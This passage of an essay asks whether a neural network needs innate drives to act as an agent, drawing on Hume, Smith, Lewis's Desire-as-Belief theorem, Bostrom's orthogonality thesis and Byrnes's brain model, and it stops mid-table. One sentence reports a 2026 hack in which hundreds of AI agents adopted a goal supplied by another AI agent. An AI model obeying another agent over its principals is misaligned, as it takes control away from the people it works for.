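# Innate drives and learned facts: whether a neural network needs motivational rules to become an agent

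## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Neural networks recognise handwriting, predict the shapes of proteins, write software and book flights. Some only answer when a person supplies an input, while others, which researchers call agents, carry out a task on their own, choosing one step after another.

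People disagree about what separates an agent from a well-informed system that only answers questions. One old answer draws on animals. A newborn mammal knows almost nothing, but hunger, pain and cold are already bad for it, and what it later learns and wants develops around these. The corresponding claim about machines is that a neural network could store any number of facts and still do nothing with them unless a built-in rule marks some outcomes as better than others. Such a rule is called an *innate drive*, or primary reward. It scores outcomes or internal states as good or bad before the learner has learned anything about them.

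A drive in this sense need not come with a feeling. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Suri gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons that more readily crosses an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Suri doubts that the worm has anything like the rich experience people report when they feel motivated.

### The parts of a learner

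Take a clerk who has just moved to a strange town and has to find lunch near the office every day.

Over a few weeks the clerk builds up a *world model*, which is what a learner has picked up about how things are and what follows from what. The clerk learns that the bakery sells soup, that its queue doubles after one o'clock, and that the path by the canal floods when it rains. The part that matters most for action is what the clerk's own actions lead to, such as how long the wait will be after leaving at ten to one. The clerk also has a *policy*, a rule for picking an action in each situation, such as turning left out of the door on dry days and going to the canteen on wet ones. A policy can be pure habit or the result of careful planning.

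A hungry clerk does not have to learn that soup is good or that a scalded tongue is bad. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, an action or a thought. After two weeks of buying soup at the same bakery, the clerk values the sight of its awning, although the awning itself gives no reward. Suppose the soup scores 10 and the clerk, on seeing the awning, expects only 4. The surprise is 10 − 4 = 6. If learning closes half of that gap, the estimate rises to 7, and the next bowl moves it to 8.5. Earlier cues, like the street corner before the awning, then gain value too, because a rise in expected reward can drive learning much as reward itself does. *Richard Sutton*, Patel's interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gives an example from chess. Taking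 an opponent's piece raises the player's estimate of winning, and that rise reinforces the move immediately, long before the game ends.

A *loss function* measures error. If a clerk expects the bakery to be open on Monday and finds it closed, the loss is the gap between forecast and fact, and learning from it means forecasting better next Monday. In a neural network, the loss is a number. For a network that predicts text, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the average loss.

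### Predicting data and changing behaviour

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network to predict some of the data from the rest. The procedure hides the next word of a sentence, or a patch of a photograph, and scores the network's guess against the original. The data already contain the answers, so nobody has to label them. *Reinforcement learning* changes behaviour by reward. The learner tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and its policy shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. The reward doesn't show what the right action would have been, so the learner has to try different actions, and these affect the situations it meets next.

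A learner that acts can use both. Sutton told Patel that the model of the world comes from everything a learner senses, with reward a small but crucial part of it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a similar division in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, in which learning shapes the world model to predict the world and the value function to predict reward. The clerk can therefore learn about the canal path without getting lunch as a reward.

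Every trained network has a loss function, which steers what it learns by adjusting its weights during training. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lists architectures, learning rules and training signals as the three ingredients of modern AI, and groups loss, cost and reward under training signals. The trained network need not represent the loss anywhere, let alone act to lower it. For example, a network trained to read digits will not seek out neater handwriting to reduce its errors. If "motivational rule" meant only a loss function, every spam filter would have one and there would be little to argue about.

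Patel proposed that a large language model, a network trained to predict text, has a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because predicting the tokens that arrive does not influence them. Sutton's answer seems right about training on existing text, but it is less obviously right once a network writes text and then reads it back, since its outputs then change what comes next.

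### Three claims in one

The idea that a network needs drives to become an agent runs together three claims:

1. Knowledge yields action only when joined to something that ranks outcomes.
2. A learner needs built-in signals to direct what it learns about.
3. Those signals are a starting point, which experience then adjusts.

A person can hold any of these without the others. The claim about action is the oldest, and philosophers usually trace it to David Hume. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates it with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The drone's map and flying skill don't determine which it delivers. A friendly goal is not enough either, because if the map marks a highway as the customer's address, the drone will deliver the pizza there. But the example leaves open where the goal comes from. A passenger can give a driverless taxi its destination,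 so the taxi needs no innate preference for that place. Levine also describes the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal supplied by another AI agent, not by a human. So a person can accept that action needs a ranking and still deny that the ranking must be innate.

The claim about learning concerns what a learner attends to, possibly long before it has any real goal. Asterisk's essay, which draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, compares people with squirrels. Humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, though the parts of the brain that do the learning have largely the same structure in both. On this account, the difference comes from built-in signals, which direct humans to faces and voices and squirrels to acorns. Engineers usually do that job for a neural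 network by picking its training data. The network could therefore learn a great deal without any drives of its own. The claim about action concerns whether it would then *do* anything.

In the claim about experience, "adjusts" can mean two things. If the clerk grows fond of rye bread, hunger may work as it always did, and the clerk may have merely learned that rye bread satisfies it. In that case the value function has changed but the reward function has not. Or years of eating rye may have changed what tastes good to the clerk, which would be a change in the reward function itself. Someone who calls drives a starting point may mean only the milder claim that *desires* (learned wants for something the learner has a concept of, such as paying off a debt) grow out of drives and experience together. Whether the drives themselves should change is a harder question.

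### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing anticipated much of this in his proposal for a "child machine" (Turing, 1950). Instead of programming an adult mind, he proposed programming something like a child's, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and then educating it. The mechanism could include reward and punishment signals, which Turing defined without presupposing feelings. A punishment makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes the events before it more likely to recur.

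Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they carry so little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, and was hit whenever the answer was "no", would take many blows before learning it. So the machine would also need "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could give it orders in some language.

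Turing's paper treats imperatives as one class of proposition that can join the machine's well-established facts. Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. It also holds that everything the teacher says is true. Combining the two can eventually put the imperative itself among the well-established facts. The machine then starts the homework, because its builder made it to act on well-established imperatives.

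In this story, the machine reasons by ordinary inference, and its wiring makes it act. That fits the idea that facts need something added to them to produce action. But Turing added only a trigger that links a kind of sentence to an act, and a machine could run on such triggers without ever comparing outcomes.

Turing also saw a puzzle in a machine that changes its own rules, since those rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. His answer is that the rules of operation stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that have only "an ephemeral validity". This is close to the milder reading of "adjusts", in which habits change within a constant design.

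### What counts as an agent

*Agency* means choosing actions for their expected outcomes, and changing those actions when the way to reach those outcomes changes. The definition requires more than producing output because even a network with random weights turns any input into numbers. Chai and Railton (2026) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people do not typically consider networks that recognise digits to be agents, nor AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, since such systems only predict and categorise.

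An observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), so watching the outputs for longer does not settle whether the system is an agent. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks as if it is pursuing that temperature perfectly. Abel, Barreto and colleagues draw on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so no behaviour can rule out the hypothesis that the system has no preferences. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls the general problem circular because, if behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the mark of agency by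 default.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In its example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right over ice. The mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the right only one time in ten, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water well, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change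 if the pipe were wider.

Thermostats fail this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves the same way. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. That seems too strict for some current systems. If a network with frozen weights reads that a bridge has closed and plans another route, it has adapted its actions to the change.

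Abel and colleagues would find a hidden choice in this test too, because somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs can look adaptive or rigid depending on that decision. This is a fair point and a good reason to treat agency as a matter of degree, as Chai and Railton do. They list seven capacities, including representing the world, having goals, planning and learning from failed expectations, and they give low but real marks to a sponge larva that swims towards light and to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room.

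Other definitions are stricter. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires that a system persist over time and work in an environment that no one has fully specified in advance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. This wording excludes anything without desires or something much like them, so it settles part of the dispute by definition. Defining an agent as something that chooses actions for their expected outcomes also tends to require something like desires, because choosing an action for its outcome means ranking that outcome above another, but it leaves open where the ranking comes from.

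The main alternatives to innate drives differ over where an AI's motivation should come from, or whether it should have any of its own. One view is that a drive to predict is enough, and that curiosity or control may grow out of it. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* says that a learner without reward that only minimises prediction error would still be intelligent. Another view is that a network can absorb its motives from human text, because predicting what people write involves learning what they want. A third is that people would be safer if an AI had no drives, whatever drives might add to it.

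## The view that facts alone move nothing to act

The classic defence of this view is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can start an action. The first kind, which includes arithmetic, deals with abstract relations. A merchant adds up an account only to find out what sum will pay a debt. The second kind deals with causes and effects. People who expect pain from something feel an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever would cause it. Reasoning discovers those causes, so someone who reasons differently will also act differently, but the impulse comes from the aversion and reasoning only directs it. People indifferent to both a cause and its effect would have no interest in knowing that one led to the other.

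Hume also argues that a passion such as anger, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so no truth can contradict it. This argument is weaker, since anger is usually anger at somebody for something. But Hume has a good account of how people talk each other out of desires. Someone longs for a fruit, learns that it tastes bad, and stops longing for it. The correction removes a false belief on which the longing depended, which changes the person's value function but not their reward function.

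Hume says that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This is his answer to the objection that people often act on cool judgement, without passion. These calm desires include instincts "originally implanted in our natures", such as the love of life and kindness to children. His claim that these instincts are innate doesn't follow from his argument about reason. A reader could accept everything Hume says about causes and effects and still think that kindness to children comes from upbringing.

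Hume's claim may also have been narrower than his followers'. Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, points out that beliefs, for Hume, are themselves a kind of feeling and can influence the passions. On this reading, only beliefs that come from reason alone can't produce action by themselves. Sandis adds that Hume thought anything could in principle cause anything, which makes it hard to say in advance that a belief can't cause an action. This seems right for a machine, since whether a stored fact affects what it does depends on how its builders, or its training, connected the two.

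### Two rooms and one map

Decision theory gives a clearer version of Hume's point. An agent in room B knows that the left door leads to water and the right door leads to food. The expected reward of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome given the action times the reward for that outcome. The probabilities come from the world model and the rewards from the reward function.

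| Reward rule | Going left (water) | Going right (food) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water 1, food 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Water 0, food 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 5 for everything | 5 | 5 | Either |

The agent has the same knowledge in every row, but the first two rows lead to opposite choices. More knowledge would not settle the choice. The agent might learn that the water is cold and the food is bread, but neither fact favours a door until cold water or bread is assigned a reward. In the last row, the reward is 5 whatever happens. An action's outcome probabilities always add up to 1, so every action has an expected reward of 5, however uncertain the agent is about the doors.

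The last row holds only if every policy collects the same number of rewards. Suppose the agent gets 5 at every step, and a third door ends the run. Walking back and forth for ten steps brings 50, while leaving at once brings 5, so the agent does better by staying, even under this supposedly neutral rule. With a reward of −5 per step, it does better by leaving. An engineer who wants an agent with no preferences has to check how many rewards each policy collects, as well as whether the rewards are equal.

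An indifferent agent may still walk through a door. A program that must output a move will output one, by chance or by a rule for breaking ties. So "facts alone move nothing" is too strong as a claim about movement, although facts alone don't favour one movement over another.

The example illustrates Hume's view more than it proves it. Decision theory represents an agent by two functions, one for what it believes and one for what it values, so it starts with knowledge and preference already separated. Someone who thinks a single belief can both describe the world and motivate action will want a reason for that separation.

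### Which way a belief fits

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1987) offered such a reason, called *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier illustrated the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows, writing down what the man buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the detective should change the list and the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

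Smith turned this into a claim about what beliefs and desires do. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief on seeing an empty shelf, but someone who *wants* milk there goes on wanting it and sets off for the shop. On this account, having a reason that moves you means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state like that desire. If no state can behave in both ways, every motivated action involves a desire as well as any beliefs.

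Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still holds that actions come from an intrinsic desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. The person acting need not be thinking about the desire. A passer-by who helps a stranger up from the pavement may think only that the stranger needs help. On Smith's account, the passer-by also has a background desire to help people in need, and would not have acted on the thought without it.

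Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, objects that real beliefs and desires don't behave this way. A teacher who draws two equal lines and adds the arrowheads that make one look longer sees unequal lines but still believes, rightly, that they are equal. Desires can fade when the world fails to match them, as when people who know they will never get good health care stop wanting it. Law also rejects the claim that no state could have both directions of fit. If somebody offered you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you managed it, the evidence would give you a reason to drop the belief and the money would give you a reason to keep it. The same state would then be subject to two opposing standards, and this involves no contradiction.

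The example of the lines on the board does show that Smith's definition needs repair, perhaps by replacing "perception" with "evidence on the whole". The pixie example is less convincing. Someone bribed to believe in pixies has a reason to keep the belief, but doesn't go out and fetch pixies, so the belief still isn't working as a desire. *The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) raises a harder case by asking why the belief that I *must* achieve some goal isn't already a demand that the world conform to it. Replying that beliefs never make such demands would assume what Smith set out to show.

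A heating controller, for example, may store the number 20 twice, once as the measured temperature and once as the target. The program replaces the first number with each new reading and runs the boiler whenever the first is lower than the second. Only the program's use of the numbers makes one a report and the other a goal. An engineer could also write a program that uses one stored item in both ways, such as a forecast that the program also acts to fulfil. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes two roles, but whether they require two separate items seems to be a further question.

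Some Humeans, philosophers who side with Hume on this question, argue that belief and desire are separate states because some people know what is right but are not moved to do it. Swartzer (2015) replies in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* that the test behind this argument would probably rule out desires as sources of motivation too.

### Beliefs about what is good

The rival view is that some beliefs can move a person by themselves. Michael Huemer argues in *Moral Motivation* that Hume's view looks plausible only because people test it on neutral facts. The belief that the airport train is about to leave favours neither boarding nor staying on the platform, but the belief that going to the airport would be *good* does pick out what to do. Sandis counts Thomas Nagel and John McDowell among the philosophers who think that the reasons that move people can consist of beliefs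 alone. Nagel grants that a person who acts also has a desire to act, but thinks that the desire can result from the judgement rather than having to come before it.

Huemer also suspects that Humeans rely on too broad a sense of "desire". If the word covers everything that moves a person, then all action comes from desire by definition, and the claim is uninteresting. In its ordinary sense, the word covers hunger and perhaps anger, but not obviously the judgement that a slice of cake is bad for you, which can keep you from eating it while you still want it.

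This complaint is fair, and it applies to arguments about AI as much as to arguments about people. Anyone who says that a network needs desires to act, and then counts whatever makes it act as a desire, has made the claim true but useless. But Huemer himself moves quickly from what a belief is about to what it does. A guidebook may state that a museum is worth visiting, which picks out a course of action as clearly as any belief could, but the guidebook does not act on it.

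The gap between stating something and doing it has a famous illustration in logic. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a short proof about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. By the end of Carroll's dialogue, Achilles has written about a thousand such statements in his notebook, and the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion. The Tortoise lacks the habit of going from premises to conclusions, and no further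 premise can supply it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, applied this argument to action in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He describes a mind that labels some actions "fuzzle". It believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, and it believes that a toddler is on the tracks. The mind won't pull the toddler off unless it also has a mechanism that carries out whatever it believes to be fuzzle. Adding "fuzzle actions should be carried out" to its beliefs doesn't help, for the same reason that C and D didn't help. The same argument applies if "fuzzle" is replaced with "good".

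For machines, I think this argument is stronger than Hume's, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what passions are. But it proves less than people sometimes think, because a mechanism that carries out whatever bears a certain label, like the trigger in Turing's child machine, doesn't have to compare outcomes. Once the mechanism is in place, Huemer's side is right about much of what it claims, since a mind that changes its view about which action is fuzzle will act differently without any other change.

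Only some of the mechanism must be there from the start, although the title of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that all of it must. No message will make a rock run a program, but a general-purpose computer can receive a new program as data and run it, because it already has the machinery for running programs. A mind could likewise start with some way of acquiring mechanisms and acquire the one for "good" later.

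### Lewis's theorem

Suppose, then, that a mind does have a link from judging something good to wanting it. The philosopher David Lewis asked in 1988 whether a rational agent's desires could simply *match* its beliefs about what is good, and he argued that they could not. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the argument and look for a way round it. Lewis called the idea *Desire as Belief*. In symbols, for any proposition A,

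V(A) = P(A is good),

where V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the agent's probability. The equation has to go on holding as the agent learns things, or it would be a coincidence.

The trouble starts when the agent learns that A is true. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the different ways A might turn out, each weighted by its probability *given A*. Learning A leaves those weights alone, so V(A) stays the same. Meanwhile the probability of "A is good" becomes what used to be its probability given A. If the equation holds both before and after, the two probabilities must have been equal all along:

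P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A).

So "A is good" has to be independent of A and stay independent whatever the agent learns. But ordinary learning can easily destroy that independence.

Ines thinks there is an even chance that the council will build a footbridge, and an even chance that the bridge would be a good thing. She takes the two questions to be unrelated. There are four cases, each with a probability of 1/4: the council builds a good bridge, builds a bad one, rejects a good one or rejects a bad one. Her desire for the bridge is 1/2, which matches her belief that it would be good. Then a friend who follows local politics assures her that this council would never reject a bad bridge. That eliminates the fourth case and leaves three, each with a probability of 1/3. (In Lewis's terms, she has learned "A or A is good".)

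The bridge is good in two of the three remaining cases, so the probability that it is good has risen to 2/3. But the council builds it in only two of the three, and it is good in one of those, so the probability that it is good *given that the council builds it* is still 1/2. Her desire is also still 1/2, because it depends only on the cases in which she gets a bridge. Her belief and desire are therefore no longer equal. This makes sense, because Ines learned only about bridges that the council rejects, which gives her no reason to be keener on one that it builds.

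Hájek and Pettit note that the same sort of example also defeats looser versions of the equation, on which desire is only close to the belief or only proportional to it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The bridge example suggests a repair. Desire could follow the probability that the bridge is good *given that the council builds it*, which was 1/2 throughout. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends the related idea that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which allows for degrees of goodness. If a bridge has a 0.2 chance of being worth 10, a 0.5 chance of being worth 4 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected goodness is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Broome shows that this idea is consistent with decision theory. *Desire Expectation Invariance* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that even Desire as Belief is consistent once it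 allows for several levels of goodness.

This supports the idea that desire can track belief, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Humeans and their opponents about motivation. Broome thinks both sides should accept the formula, which gives how strong a person's desire ought to be, given their beliefs about goodness. The formula would be the same whether those beliefs or some separate drive caused the desire.

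Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and describe three ways to escape it. Opponents of Hume could adopt a form of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it would be evidence for. They could also say that decision theory cannot express their view, or that the result applies only to impossibly ideal reasoners. The third escape matters most for brains and neural networks, because neither revises its probabilities exactly as the theorem requires. A network whose wants were nothing but beliefs about goodness could still be built, though it would, at worst, be less than perfectly rational.

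Hájek and Pettit reply that the proof holds the meaning of "A is good" fixed while the agent's probabilities change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", the sentence's claim changes with the speaker's state of mind, and the proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy a victory. Hájek and Pettit answer that respectable theories of ethics have this dependence on the agent's state of mind. For example, some hold that the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, so what is right for a person depends on what that person believes.

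The "I approve" version does little to support the view that facts can motivate on their own. An agent that wants what it believes it approves of must already rank some things above others by how much it approves of them. The version about expected goodness is more promising because the agent's beliefs themselves contain the ranking.

Campbell (2017) goes further in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, arguing that Lewis's proof is unsound because it relies on an assumption that is false given Lewis's own principles. Even if Campbell is wrong, the theorem does not rule out every view Hume's opponents could hold. It refutes the claim that desire equals, nearly equals or is proportional to the probability that a thing is good, but only for perfectly rational agents and with the meaning of "good" held constant.

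### Clever agents with strange goals

If knowledge doesn't settle what an agent wants, a very capable agent could apparently want almost anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

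Hume's view supports the thesis by answering the objection that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, and those beliefs would bring certain motives. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh those motives. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire.

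Huemer gives a serious reason to doubt this view. He thinks that there are objective facts about what is good, that people are sometimes aware of them, and that this awareness can move people to act. If so, a mind far better than ours at discovering facts should discover more of these, and it would be odd if it went on counting sand. Bostrom answers that his thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality in some richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning.

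I think the answer is sound if intelligence just means planning skill, because a brilliant sand-counter is then easy to conceive. It is harder to say whether planning skill can become very great without an understanding of what is worth planning for, and conceiving of the sand-counter doesn't settle that. Bostrom acknowledges a related point, that a combination of mind and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. The thesis also doesn't explain how the sand-counter got its goal.

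### From a ranking to an innate one

Hume's view of motivation can seem to imply that some drives are innate. Humeans hold, as Swartzer explains, that reasoning can't produce a desire unless some earlier motivational state plays a part. A commuter wants money to buy a bicycle, and wants the bicycle to get to work on time. If each desire came by reasoning from an earlier one, the chain has to start with a motivational state that didn't come from reasoning. It is natural to suppose that this first state was there from birth.

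But a want that doesn't come from reasoning need not be innate. Smokers weren't born craving nicotine, and they didn't reason their way into craving it. Training can likewise give a network a preference without any reasoning by the network. So the two-room agent needs something that ranks water above food before it can use its map to decide to go left, but that ranking could have come from a designer, from training or from a thirsty person who asked it for a drink.

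The ranking also doesn't need to be stored in a separate part of the agent. An engineer could build an agent that favours water by giving it a map and a separate table of rewards. Training could also produce a single network that favours water without containing such a table. It goes left to reach the water, and would go right if someone moved the water there.

The ranking need not be simple either. Huemer's list of what moves people includes hunger, fear, long-term self-interest and judgements about what is right. Smith, who sides with Hume, thinks that even intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism, so a Humean agent can revise its wants as it reflects. A short fixed list of built-in rewards is one design that would satisfy Hume's argument, but we would need a different kind of evidence to show that brains use it or that machines should.

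## The view that a built-in steering system must teach the learner

An animal may need a ranking of outcomes before it can act on what it knows. Steven Byrnes argues that this ranking comes from a mostly hard-wired part of the brain, which also trains the rest. He set out this account in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of online essays first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do more or less everything people do with their minds.) His central claim, stated in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a built-in reward function.

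### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts must learn before they are useful. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the *learning subsystem*. It includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles language, planning and much of perception; the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions; and the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. These parts start out like a neural network with random weights, and their first outputs may do no more than make a baby twitch. On this view, genes supply the rules for learning, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, but nothing like trained weights.

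The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the remaining tenth or less and works from birth. In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes compares its contents to the parts of tax software that spell out one regulation after another. Some of its circuits act directly on the body, while others send training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem. A few circuits change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, which requires little more than keeping a running tally.

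Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people learn such different things with similar learning machinery because their brainstems reward different things. As a simplification, he says a squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts in autumn and a human's sends one for social status. In the same way, one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. The researcher Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, explains that the signals don't simply reward survival and offspring because those results come too late to teach a young animal, and an animal that dies can't learn from its death. Natural selection instead favoured rewards for things that help an animal survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth and play.

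The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is probably the most contested part of the account. Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for it. Newborns seem to move their eyes, heads and limbs without help from the cortex, which gradually takes control over the first year and beyond. The areas of the cortex that handle vision, speech and planning have much the same structure, which makes sense if they are the same kind of learner receiving different data. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion cells that mix incoming signals, apparently at random on a small scale, and the rest of the brain can't use a random mixture without first learning what is in it.

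Psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, would probably disagree with Byrnes. Some evidence from vision also seems to contradict his hypothesis. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters sewed shut before the animals had seen anything. Byrnes can answer that the cortex may already have been learning from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. This answer is reasonable, since blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because finding a useful ability at birth no longer shows that it was there before any learning. Much of Byrnes's account of drives, however, needs only the weaker, undisputed claim that people learn concepts like debt and job title.

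### Why hard-wired rules need their own senses

A mouse that sees a dark shape growing larger overhead runs away without having learned that hawks are dangerous. Trial and error would be a poor way to learn this reaction, since the first error could be fatal.

Byrnes argues that the reaction can't start from the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so will depend on how the animal's learning goes, so genes can't specify in advance a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running. Mammals have a second visual system in the brainstem, the *superior colliculus*, whose mostly innate detectors pick out motion, faces and threats. Taste and smell have similar pairs of systems. Even in fruit flies, odour signals go both to a centre for learning and to a separate region for innate responses.

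The neuroscientist David Linden has called this duplication an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes thinks it is good design and that an engineer building a brain-like AI should copy it. If he is right about the cortex, his conclusion seems correct, because a fixed rule can only respond to an input whose meaning is also fixed.

### How a drive can reach a learned concept

Simple detectors can pick out a looming shadow or a sweet taste, but not an insult. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark stings, and he thinks the sting comes ultimately from an innate drive to feel liked or admired. But his brain represents Rita, politics and the implication of her remark as patterns of cortical activity that he acquired during his lifetime, so his genes couldn't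 have specified a connection from those particular neurons to the drive. His brain could learn the connection only if something supplied the right answers for it to learn from.

Cognitive scientists call this a *symbol grounding problem*, a problem of how the symbols inside a system get connected to what they stand for. Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution, in which case his theory of the brain would be wrong.

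Goslings suggest that an innate drive can have a learned target. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes sketches a mechanism for this, which he considers plausible but hasn't checked closely against the research. A crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those few hours, each response trains a circuit in the learning subsystem to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, leaving a circuit that recognises one particular goose. Genes specify where the circuit's output goes, so hard-wired circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close to her. The crude detector would also explain why goslings sometimes imprint on boots and boxes.

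### Thought assessors

Byrnes's general solution has the same structure. He proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of *thought assessors*, circuits that each learn to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps, start tears or get the body ready to flee. They work in a loop:

1. The cortex produces a thought, which could be a plan, a memory or a perception.
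2. Each assessor uses the activity in the cortex to predict its own steering signal. One of them predicts how good or bad the steering subsystem will rate the thought overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own senses, such as pain or hunger, and reacts. It may go along with a prediction or override it.
4. The reaction trains the assessors, which adjust to predict it better next time.
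5. If the overall rating is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is bad, the cortex moves on to a different thought.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks hard-wired circuits make a baby laugh when they detect mild signs of danger, as in tickling, but no sign of serious trouble. Suppose a father plays peekaboo with a baby, hiding behind a blanket, while a lamp is on. A much simplified assessor for laughter receives two signals from the cortex, one for "father behind blanket" and one for "lamp on". Both signals start with a weight of 0. The assessor predicts laughter by adding the weights of the active signals, and after each event the weight of each active signal changes by half the prediction error.

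| Event | Prediction | Laughter | New weight, father | New weight, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father hides, lamp on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lamp on, no game | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
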